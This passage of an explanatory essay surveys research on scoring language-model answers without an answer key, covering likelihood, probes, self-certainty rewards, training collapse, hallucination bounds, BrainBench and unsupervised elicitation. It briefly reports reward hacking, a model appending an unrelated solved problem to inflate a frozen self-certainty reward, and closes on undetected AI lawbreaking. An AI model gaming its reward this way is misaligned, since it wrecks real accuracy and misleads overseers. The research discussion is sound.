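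This is the AUROC formula applied to the answers to a single question. One of the questions is which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The table gives four scores for each of six answers, using Google's Gemma 2 9B.

| Answer | Likelihood | Likelihood per token | P(True) | Internal classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
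| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Likelihood ranks three of them correctly, placing "Volvo" above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none. Averaging per token leaves only two correct, because it moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo". P(True) does better, but it gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, and a tie doesn't count as correct. The last column shows the only method that ranks all eight pairs correctly, a probe of the model's internal activity while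 it processes the question and the answer.

Gekhman and colleagues ran this comparison on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, using instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each model answered each question 1,000 times, and another language model compared the answers with the known correct answer. For 64% of the questions, the correct answer never came up, so the researchers added it to that question's list of answers.

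P(True) ranked more pairs correctly than either form of likelihood for every model and type of question. The probe beat P(True) every time, by a relative 40% on average (for example, 70% of pairs ranked correctly instead of 50%). The advantage averaged 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

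Gekhman and colleagues call this gap hidden knowledge. But they trained the probe on labelled answers to about 2,000 other questions of the same four types, an advantage the other scores didn't have. They also tried only three scores based on the model's output, and a better prompt for P(True) might narrow the gap. The results are good evidence that the network contains information that doesn't appear in its answers, but they don't show how an evaluator could extract it without labels.

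Two later papers also attribute the problem to retrieval. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and concluded that the strongest had stored over 95% of them, so most of their errors came from failing to recall a stored fact. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that reasoning before answering can help a model recall facts it otherwise almost never produces, even when the question requires no logical steps. Part of the benefit came from writing down related facts, and part from the extra computation that any additional tokens allow.

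### Picking one answer out of many

A model normally writes its default answer by taking the most probable token at each step, which doesn't always produce the most probable answer. Suppose the first word of one answer has a probability of 0.6 and the rest of it 0.5, while the first word of another has 0.4 and the rest 0.9. The default is the first answer, with a total probability of 0.30, although the second has 0.36. Drawing many samples and keeping the most probable one can find the second answer.

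Gekhman and colleagues tested how much this helps on their questions. The accuracies are averages over the three models.

| Answer chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random sample | 13.3% |
| The default answer | 21.2% |
| The most frequent of 1,000 samples | 22.0% |
| The likeliest of 1,000 samples | 22.3% |
| The sample the probe scored highest | 23.7% |
| A correct sample whenever there was one | 44.3% |

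Choosing the likeliest sample gained only about one point over the default answer. For another 22% of the questions, at least one sample was correct, but a wrong one had a higher likelihood. Gekhman and colleagues note that some of those correct samples were probably lucky guesses. When they added the known answer to any set of samples that lacked it, the probe's accuracy rose to 32.0%, so missing answers had also limited its accuracy.

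Likelihood has done better on reasoning tasks. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) use "sharpening" to mean any process that shifts a model towards the replies it is most certain of, and they mostly measure certainty by log-likelihood. Computing the likelihood of a given reply is easy, but finding the most probable reply can be computationally infeasible, so a model can be better at scoring replies than at finding good ones.

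One study drew 50 replies per question and kept the most likely one, using several models and tests of mathematics, logic and science. The most likely reply was more accurate than a random sample for every combination of model and test, but more accurate than the default answer for only some. Accuracy sometimes fell as the number of samples grew. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the most likely replies from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct were short and left out the reasoning. Ranking replies by average log-likelihood per token, or taking the most frequent answer, generally gave larger gains.

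*When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) helps explain why the results vary so much. It compares probability and correctness in Qwen and Olmo models on six tests. Across questions, more probable answers tended to be correct more often, especially in mathematics and in models with further training. Among answers to the same question, the correlation was often weak and about as likely to be negative as positive.

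A likely reason for the difference is that easy questions tend to produce replies that are both probable and correct. Probability can then show which questions are easy for a model without showing which of its replies to a hard question is right. Statement ranking also compares candidates for a single question, so it may have the same problem. But its candidates share most of their wording, whereas sampled solutions can differ in length, style and method, all of which affect their probability.

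Other measures of confidence may suit long replies better. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, proposed a score that uses the probabilities of all the tokens the model could have written. For a reply of $n$ tokens, let $m_i$ be the average log-probability of all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary at position $i$. Then

$$\text{self-certainty}=-\log V-\frac{m_1+m_2+\dots+m_n}{n}$$

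The score is zero if the model assigns every token the same probability, and it rises as the probability concentrates on a few tokens. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give a score of 0.43, while 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08. The score at a given position does not depend on which token the model wrote there, whereas log-likelihood uses only the probability of that token.

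Kang and colleagues tested self-certainty on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with four sets of mathematics and programming questions. Average accuracy was 46.0% for the default answer, 52.7% for the reply with the highest self-certainty and 56.2% for the most frequent answer. On one set of mathematics questions, accuracy kept improving up to 64 samples per question when replies were chosen by self-certainty, but stopped improving after 16 when they were chosen by perplexity. Choosing by perplexity often selected replies that never reached an answer, such as repetitive ones.

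Counting answers worked better than self-certainty alone. In a combined method, the reply ranked $r$ out of $N$ casts $(N-r+1)^p$ votes for its answer. This reached 56.5%, less than half a percentage point above simple counting. The best exponent $p$ depended on the number of samples, and finding it requires questions with known answers. Self-certainty is more useful for tasks such as writing programs, where counting fails because samples are rarely identical.

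### Confidence as a reward

Drawing 50 or 1,000 samples for every question takes a lot of computation, so researchers have tried to train the model to give the preferred answer on the first attempt. Huang and colleagues trained two models on the most likely of 50 replies to each question. Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19% over its original default answers on mathematics problems from the MATH collection, but by only 1.8% on GSM8K. These are relative gains from cases where selection had already worked well. The researchers also reported the best version from each training run, which would be hard to identify without known answers.

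Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used self-certainty as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model wrote seven solutions to each problem. Each solution's self-certainty $u_i$ determined how the training changed its probability:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{u_i-\text{mean}(u)}{\text{std}(u)}$$

Training made solutions with a positive value more probable and those with a negative value less probable. The standard version of this procedure, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), instead rewards solutions that match a known answer. A third version rewarded solutions that matched the model's own most frequent answer. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 3B after training on 7,500 MATH problems.

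| Test | Before training | Known answers | Most frequent answer | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.3% | 82.6% | 82.0% | 79.2% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 54.4% | 63.6% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (writing programs) | 9.3% | 8.5% | 8.6% | 15.3% |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 23.6% | 34.1% | 29.9% | 41.6% |

On mathematics, the two rewards that used no known answers did nearly as well as the one that used them. Self-certainty was clearly the best on the programming tests, though the training problems contained no programming. The models trained on it began to reason in words before answering, which may explain part of that advantage.

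Some of the improvement probably came from learning to write readable solutions, which can raise a model's score a great deal without making it any better at mathematics. The smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but before training it had mostly responded to chat prompts with repetitive nonsense.

### Why the favourite gains

These methods usually penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point $\pi_0$. With reward $r$ and a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible result of training has a known form:

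$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, applied this to the reward for giving the most frequent answer. Replies with that answer have a reward of 1 and all others 0. If the most frequent answer starts with probability $p$, its new probability is

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

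In the Volvo example, "BMW" starts with a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" with 0.012. With $\beta=1$, one full round of this training would raise "BMW" to 0.90 and lower "Volvo" to 0.005. A second round would bring them to 0.96 and 0.002. The formula doesn't take into account which answer is correct. He et al. prove that if the most frequent answer stays the same and training keeps making it more probable, its probability approaches 1.

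Using log-likelihood as the reward has a similar effect. The formula then raises each reply's original probability to the power $1+1/\beta$, which squares it when $\beta=1$, and rescales the results to add up to one. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) draws replies from this kind of distribution without any training. It also found that on MATH500, a model trained with known answers wrote replies that were among the most probable for the original model. Rewarding confidence can thus shift a model in the same direction as rewarding correctness when its most probable answers are usually right. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that training with known answers also concentrates probability on a single reply, but a correct one.

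He and colleagues checked the prediction by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with the average log-probability per token as the reward. For 22 of them, the default answer stayed right or stayed wrong while the model became more certain of it. The default answer changed from wrong to right for two problems and from right to wrong for one.

In one test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems for which the model's most frequent answer was almost always wrong, and rewarded the model for giving that answer. Its scores on two mathematics competitions still rose, so a higher test score doesn't show that the answers rewarded in training were correct. The model seems to have become more likely in general to give its most frequent answer, which helps on any problem where that answer is right.

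### When training continues

The gains don't last. He and colleagues trained the same model on about 17,000 mathematics problems, rewarding the most frequent answer. At first the model did as well as it did when rewarded for matching known answers, but then its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They varied four main training settings and tried five kinds of reward, but even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 training steps. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports runs on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in which self-certainty rose as accuracy on MATH problems fell to zero.

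All the rewards eventually failed, in different ways. Rewarding the total probability of a reply made replies too short, because each added token can only lower the total. Rewards that averaged over tokens led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Rewarding self-certainty or agreement with the most frequent answer worked the longest.

A frozen scorer can also fail. Zhao and colleagues had the original model compute the self-certainty of the replies instead of updating the scorer along with the model in training. After about 100 steps, the trained model began to append an unrelated, already solved problem to its replies, which raised the reward and ruined accuracy. Updating the scorer prevented this in their experiments, but the later collapses happened even with an updated scorer.

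Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, studied the problem in programming. Two of them had helped develop the self-certainty reward. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that already wrote long chains of reasoning, and they trained it on 6,753 programming problems. When the reward came from running the programs on test cases, accuracy on LiveCodeBench reached 15.4% by step 100. With one confidence reward, accuracy reached 16.6% at step 30 and then declined. With self-certainty, it was down to 9.3% by step 200.

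The average reply shrank from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer under all four confidence rewards, compared with about 5,300 when the reward came from testing the programs. Confidence rose for both right and wrong programs and became less useful for telling them apart. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues had found that training on self-certainty improved the separation between right and wrong answers on MATH500. The two studies used different models and tasks, and Jin and colleagues measured the separation after the replies had already shrunk.

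Stopping early limits the damage but brings little benefit in this case. When Jin and colleagues switched the reward from self-certainty to test results at step 50, the model reached 15.1%, about the same as with test results from the start. When they switched at step 105, it reached only 12.0%. Training on confidence first could therefore reduce the number of test cases needed, provided that the switch happens early enough. The reward can't be used to time the switch, because it keeps rising during the collapse.

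In He and colleagues' experiments, training stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more, though every run had the same number of steps. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation based on a simplified model in which each problem has two possible answers. Some parameters each affect only one problem, while a shared parameter pushes all the answers in the same direction, such as towards a particular number.

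With $N$ problems, the parameters for any one problem receive only $1/N$ of the training signal, while the shared parameter receives the signal from all of them. Adding problems therefore slows down the process by which each one settles on its own favourite. That leaves more time for a small shared bias to grow, until it overrides the favourites and every problem gets the same answer. Ding estimates the number of problems at which this starts to happen as

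$$N_c\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,G}$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the initial bias, $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared parameter's effect, and $G$ is larger when the model starts out less certain. If $\lambda$ doubles, about a quarter as many problems are enough to cause collapse. In a small neural network, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back, which supports the mechanism. However, the theory's forecasts of which networks would collapse were right no more often than a rule that always predicted collapse.

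He and colleagues found that, among seven models, those that took longer to collapse under the most-frequent-answer reward later gained more from training with known answers. They suggest using the time to collapse to choose a model for such training, and say the measure needs no correct answers. But they define collapse as the point where the reward agrees with the correct answers less than 1% of the time, so measuring it this way does require them.

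Training without an answer key worked better when the model could check its work. He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models arithmetic puzzles that require combining given numbers to reach a target, and rewarded the models according to their own verdicts on their solutions. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200 and then recovered, while the share of solved puzzles kept rising. An instruction-tuned model went from solving just over 60% of the puzzles to more than 80%. Checking a solution to such a puzzle is much easier than finding one, but a model that can't recall who makes the Volvo B58 can't check its answer with a similar calculation.

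Training with known answers makes a large difference for facts of that kind. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding a model's rare correct answers can make it reliably recall facts that it almost never produced before, as long as the right answer comes up occasionally during training. A reward for confidence or agreement would usually make the right answer even rarer, because the model gives a different answer more often.

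## What can be concluded without an answer key

Like training on confidence, ranking statements about an open question treats a model's top-ranked answer the same way whether it is right or wrong. Suppose that on two questions a model gives one answer 3.5 times the probability of its rival, and that this answer is true on the first question but a popular misconception on the second. Both questions have a log-likelihood gap of 1.25 and a softmax confidence of 0.78. Anything else an evaluator could calculate from these scores would also match, so any rule based on them that accepts the true answer also accepts the false one.

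If a model ranks two answers to each of 100 questions, its scores are compatible with any number of its top-ranked answers being correct, from 0 to 100. To estimate the model's accuracy without an answer key, an evaluator has to assume some connection between the scores and the truth.

Measured calibration doesn't remove the need for that assumption. It is an average over questions with known answers, and it applies to a new question only if that question resembles them. Recalibration already failed to carry over from one set of trivia questions to another. Open questions may differ even more from a test set, since they are often open because the evidence is scarce or contradictory.

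### Likelihood as a test of validity

Even with perfect training text, a model could not learn many truths. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about this. The paper aims to explain why models produce plausible falsehoods, but its proof uses a model's likelihood to test whether a text is valid, much as an evaluator of statements would.

All plausible texts fall into either a set $V$ of valid texts or a set $E$ of errors, which contain $|V|$ and $|E|$ texts. The training texts are all valid and follow a probability distribution $p$. The trained model gives each text $x$ a probability $\hat p(x)$, and its error rate, err, is the probability that it generates an error.

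Now imagine an exam in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in training, and half are errors picked at random. The test accepts a text if $\hat p(x)>1/|E|$ and rejects it otherwise. The share of items it misjudges is $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". The theorem is

$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

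The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between the share of training texts the test accepts and the share of the model's own texts it accepts. If the test misclassifies 30% of the exam, there are 100 errors for every valid text, and $\delta$ is 0.02, then at least 57% of what the model generates is wrong.

The proof treats the two kinds of misjudgment separately. An error that the test accepts makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the exam, but the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the test's rate of misjudgments on the exam.

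The share of training text below the threshold is twice the share of the exam made up of valid texts that the test rejects. The total probability the model puts below the threshold is within $\delta$ of that share of training text. Each valid text below the threshold has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so together they account for at most $|V|/|E|$. The rest of the model's probability below the threshold must belong to errors.

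The theorem also implies that a model with a small $\delta$ that rarely generates falsehoods is a good judge of validity, provided that errors far outnumber valid texts. An evaluator can estimate $\delta$ without an answer key, by comparing how often training texts and generated texts pass the threshold, but would need one to know that the model rarely generates falsehoods. A small $\delta$ alone shows little about knowledge, because a model that gives every text the same probability has a $\delta$ of zero.

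For multiple-choice questions with one right answer among $C$, Kalai and colleagues prove a version without $\delta$. For at least one threshold,

$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\left(1-\frac1C\right)\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$$

If a model puts 30% of its probability on wrong answers to four-option questions, some threshold misclassifies at most 20% of the exam, but finding that threshold requires known answers.

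### Birthdays and facts seen once

Birthdays show the limit most clearly. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, ignoring leap years. If someone's birthday never appeared in the training text, a model can do no better than give every date a probability of 1/365. This is slightly below the threshold of 1/364, so the test rejects all 365 dates, including the right one, and misjudges exactly half the exam. Since it accepts nothing, $\delta$ is zero, and by the theorem the error rate is at least 1 − 1/364, or 0.99725. The actual error rate is 364/365, or 0.99726.

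Ranking the 365 statements doesn't help, because they all tie and a random pick has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. A real model wouldn't produce exact ties, but it might prefer a date because it is common in text, which has nothing to do with the person. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

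How often this happens depends on how many facts the training text leaves out, which can be estimated from the facts it contains exactly once. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If many items in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more that don't appear at all. The share of the sample made up of items that appear only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new.

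Suppose a training set has 100 million mentions of birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. About 20% of further mentions would then concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. For $N$ training examples, of which a share $\text{sr}$ (the singleton rate) are facts seen once, Kalai and colleagues prove that with a probability of at least 99%

$$\text{err}\ \ge\ \text{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

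Here $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, which is 364 for birthdays. If $\delta$ is zero, the error rate in this example is at least 18%. The model may have memorised the 20 million birthdays it saw once, but their number indicates how many others it never saw. The bound is nearly tight, since a model that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses evenly on the rest has an error rate close to the singleton rate.

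The result applies only to arbitrary facts, which no rule or pattern can predict. In an earlier version of the argument, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) contrast what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday with the fact that 572 is less than 120,523. A model can get the comparison right without having seen it, because it can learn the rule. Kalai and Vempala also see no statistical reason for models to invent the titles of publications, which usually appear in many places.

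An evaluator who doesn't know the answers can still check what kind of answer each question has. If the answer is arbitrary and unlikely to be in the training text, there is no reason to trust the ranking, however large the gap between the scores. If the answer follows a pattern visible in other cases, the ranking may be better than chance.

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real text contains misconceptions, which Kalai and colleagues expect to raise error rates further.

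### Predicting the results of experiments

The result of a new experiment is not in the training text, but it is not arbitrary either, because it depends on the same biology as earlier experiments. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) built a test called BrainBench around such results in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. This test is one of the strongest cases for ranking by likelihood.

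Neuroscientists rewrote the findings in 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023, leaving the background and methods unchanged. For example, they might swap the roles of two brain regions or change "decreases" to "increases" wherever the text required it. Each model processed the original and altered versions separately, and the version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

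The 15 models averaged 81.4% and the 171 human experts averaged 63.4%, while guessing would get 50%. Counting only the 20% of participants who reported the most expertise on each item raised the human average to 66.2%. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as larger ones. Base models did better than their chat versions, so further training doesn't always help when the score is a likelihood.

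A model might have picked the original because editing made the other version read less smoothly. Luo and colleagues tested the models on the altered sentences alone, and accuracy fell sharply. Accuracy also fell when they mixed in sentences from other abstracts in the same field. The models were therefore using information about the particular study, such as its methods. An altered finding might still clash with a conclusion elsewhere in the abstract, though the editors were instructed to prevent this.

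The models might also have seen the abstracts in training, and Luo and colleagues checked for this in three ways.

- **Compression.** A memorised passage should have an unusually low perplexity for a text that an ordinary compression program can't shrink much. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, and the BrainBench abstracts didn't.
- **Publication date.** Abstracts from early 2023 had more time to reach the training text, but the models did no better on them than on later ones.
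- **A new model.** Luo and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out preprints and the test items. It still beat the human experts.

The compression check is weak evidence. For models with known training data, the check gave heavily overlapping results for scientific articles inside and outside that data, so it can miss a text that a model has seen once. Results from the newly trained model are much better evidence, because that model couldn't have seen the abstracts.

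Choices tended to be more accurate when the difference in perplexity was larger, so an evaluator could use that difference to decide which predictions to trust more. Luo and colleagues call this calibration, but it is closer to what earlier sections call discrimination.

Later work used the same rule in other settings. *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* (2024) reported that small models trained only on neuroscience text can match the experts. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) trained models on text written backwards, and these models also did very well on BrainBench. In theory, the direction shouldn't matter, because the chain rule gives a text the same total probability in any order. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) found that real models give different totals for different orders. *Scientific capabilities and deployment sustainability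 of small-scale LLMs in biological wastewater treatment* (2026) applied the choice between original and altered abstracts to wastewater engineering.

BrainBench's answer key records what a journal published, and some published findings are false. If a field tends to publish a certain kind of mistaken result, a model that has learned this tendency gains points for predicting such results. Ranking by perplexity also favours unsurprising results by design. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) links high perplexity to papers that later change their field, so the method may do worst on the most important discoveries.

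### Asking the question in another form

When nobody has the results yet, an evaluator can at least ask the same question in several forms and see whether the answer changes. Two different answers to one question can't both be right. If a model changes its answer on a share $d$ of the questions, its average accuracy over the two versions can be no higher than

$$1-\frac d2$$

A model that changes 30% of its answers is therefore right at most 85% of the time on average, and the evaluator can establish this without knowing any of the correct answers. There is no similar minimum, because a model that never changes its answers could be right on all the questions or on none.

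Rewording often exposes such changes. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded 100 MMLU questions to refer to things indirectly. Six models' accuracy fell by an average of 7.0 points, and by 19.8 points in law and in ethics. In a larger sample, 13.8% of the questions showed signs of having appeared in training text, most often in the subjects where rewording lowered accuracy the most. This suggests that some correct answers depended on familiar wording. But rewording is unlikely to expose a misconception that people already express in many ways.

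Changing the order of the options, as Robinson and colleagues did, is an even simpler check. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SO-Arena*, applied it to 18 "System One" models, which give probabilities for a fixed list of options without writing out any reasoning. Each question appeared in its original order and in 12 others. If $A$ is the share of reorderings in which a model keeps its original answer, and $p_e$ is the share expected from random picks, then its stability is

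$$S=\frac{A-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

With four options, $p_e$ is 0.25, so a model that keeps its answer 85% of the time has a stability of 0.8. Fourteen of the 18 models scored above 0.8. Models changed their answers much more often on questions they had originally got wrong, so a change is a useful warning that the original answer may be wrong.

Stability alone is much less informative. The model Jeva-4B had a perfect stability of 1 because it processes each option separately, but its capability score was 51.6, compared with 70.2 for the best System One models. Statement ranking would also score 1 for the same reason, even if its answers were poor.

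The benchmark also tests whether a model can detect that none of the options is right. This ability would be valuable for open questions, where the evaluator's list may not contain the true answer. But the test removes the correct option from each question, so it requires questions with known answers.

Negation provides a stricter check, because a claim and its negation should have probabilities that add up to 1. If a model gives both "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" a P(True) of 0.8, at least one of the scores is badly wrong. Scores of 0.8 and 0.2 pass the check, but a model could also give those scores to a misconception and its negation.

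Contrast-consistent search, a method from 2022, looks for truth in a model's internal activity by finding a direction along which claims and their negations get confident and opposite values. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) note in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that it often fails because many other features meet the same condition. For example, a feature that tracks whether a character in the prompt believes a claim also takes opposite values for the claim and its negation. The method also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Wen and colleagues tried both ends and used known answers to find and report the more accurate one.

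### When models share their errors

Asking several models can provide a more independent check, depending on how much their errors overlap. If 15 models are each right 70% of the time on two-option questions, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 95% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the vote is right only 70% of the time, and their perfect agreement makes it look more reliable than it is.

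Even with independent errors, agreement doesn't fully determine accuracy. Two models with the same accuracy $a$ agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

$$a^2+(1-a)^2$$

If the models agree on 58% of the questions, their accuracy could be 70% or 30%. To decide between these, the evaluator has to assume that the models do better than chance, and this assumption fails on questions chosen because they have popular wrong answers.

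In practice, the errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on public tests and found that pairs of models often agreed even when both were wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, though the companies have disclosed no direct link between the models. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, so choosing better models doesn't make the check more independent.

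The models in a vote can also differ greatly in accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions written and reviewed for the study. Accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). A simple vote counts the weakest model as much as the strongest, and an evaluator needs an answer key to find out which models are more accurate.

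People may provide a more independent check on a model's answers than another model does. On BrainBench, the items that were difficult for one model tended to be difficult for other models (average correlation 0.75), but much less so for human experts (0.15). A human expert who agrees with a model therefore adds more evidence than a second model about as accurate as the expert.

### Labels that predict one another

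Wen and colleagues developed a more ambitious substitute for an answer key, called internal coherence maximisation. It looks for a set of "true" and "false" labels that make sense together, rather than judging each claim separately. Suppose the claims are that Australia's capital is Canberra, that Australia's capital is Sydney, that Canada's capital is Ottawa, and that Canada's capital is Toronto. If the first three are labelled true, false and true, a model can easily predict "false" for the fourth. If they are labelled true, true and false, there is no clear pattern to continue.

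For a set $D$ of claims $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid x_i,D_{-i})-I(D)$$

Here $D_{-i}$ is the set of all the other labelled claims, which appear as examples in the model's prompt. $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to one question that are both labelled "true". The constant $\alpha$, usually between 20 and 50, balances the two parts.

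Trying every set of labels would take far too long, so the method searches step by step. It starts with about eight claims that have random labels. At each step, it picks a claim, gives it the label the model finds most probable, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by $\Delta$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$. The temperature $T$ starts at 10 and declines, so the search can undo poor early choices but becomes less likely to accept a lower score later. A fall of 5 has a 61% chance of acceptance at the start and less than a 1% chance when $T$ reaches 1.

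Wen and colleagues then trained base models on the labels and tested them on new examples. The table compares these models with ones trained on reference labels and ones trained on labels from GPT-4o.

| Task | Labels from the search | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging answers in TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| Checking solutions to GSM8K problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
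| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |
| Identifying which blog post a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

The reference labels were correct answers except on Alpaca, where they came from individual human annotators. On the blog posts, people were right only 60% of the time, so the method drew out an ability that human labels would not have drawn out. Wen and colleagues also used a version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's own human labels, scoring higher in chat and safety and lower in mathematics and programming.

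The most striking result is on TruthfulQA, where the models had evidently learned enough to distinguish most misconceptions from facts, even though a likelihood ranking might favour the misconceptions. Some of this success may come from surface clues such as negation, since labels based on such a clue also predict one another.

Wen and colleagues ruled out the possibility that bad labels had little effect on the models. They made other sets of labels with the same number of errors, placed at random, and these gave clearly worse results. They suspect that the labels from the search fit the model's own understanding better. If so, the remaining errors are consistent with the other labels, and a coherence score can't detect them.

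### When something other than truth is coherent

In the example with the capitals, the labels false, true, false and true are also coherent, because they pick out Sydney and Toronto, the largest city in each country. The word "true" in the prompt steers the model towards the intended reading, but only if the model already has a strong representation of what the evaluator wants.

Wen and colleagues tested the method on pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than chance, since nothing in the model's idea of a good poem involves the sun. The search can also give every claim the same label, which makes the labels very easy to predict. Without the penalty for contradictions, this almost always happened on Alpaca but rarely on TruthfulQA. Anthropic adds that the basic method can't handle long texts, because many labelled examples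 have to fit into one prompt.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for the successes. It treats the most coherent set of answers as the one with the shortest description, given what the model learned from its training text. A model trained on a vast amount of text is the best available guide to which descriptions should be short. But this makes the method depend on patterns in what people write, and a widely held false belief can be one of the simplest of those patterns.

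In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues compared the method with simpler techniques on the same datasets to see which parts of it matter (*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*). In one of these techniques, bootstrapped prompting, the model labels some examples, puts those labels in the next prompt, and repeats. This often produced labels about as accurate as those of the full search. They also found that training on the model's own labels matched training on correct labels with about 2,000 examples, but not with about 30,000. With that many examples, correct labels probably teach the model something new instead of only drawing out what it has already learned.

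In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested bootstrapped prompting, contrast-consistent search and other methods under conditions closer to real use. They didn't run the full search by Wen and colleagues, so their results apply to it only indirectly.

In one experiment, GSM8K problems included an added character who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation or a change of tense lowered it much less, which suggests that the methods follow whatever feature stands out most to the model. The same problem appeared with political statements. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method's labels matched the statement's political leaning better than its factual accuracy.

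Another test mixed the mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give confident scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the opinions, but the methods gave about equally confident scores to both. Some open questions may also have no definite answer, and a confident score wouldn't show which ones.

A third experiment involved computer commands, some of them malicious. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that used only those examples had an AUROC above 0.75. A classifier trained on labelled comparisons of numbers reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter version. A few easy questions with known answers can therefore help with a harder task, but it is hard to predict whether they will.

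Canavan and colleagues could measure these failures because they had correct labels for every test set. They warn that a method used to detect something people can't check, such as an AI system breaking the law in ways humans wouldn't notice, could fail without anyone finding out until the damage is done.
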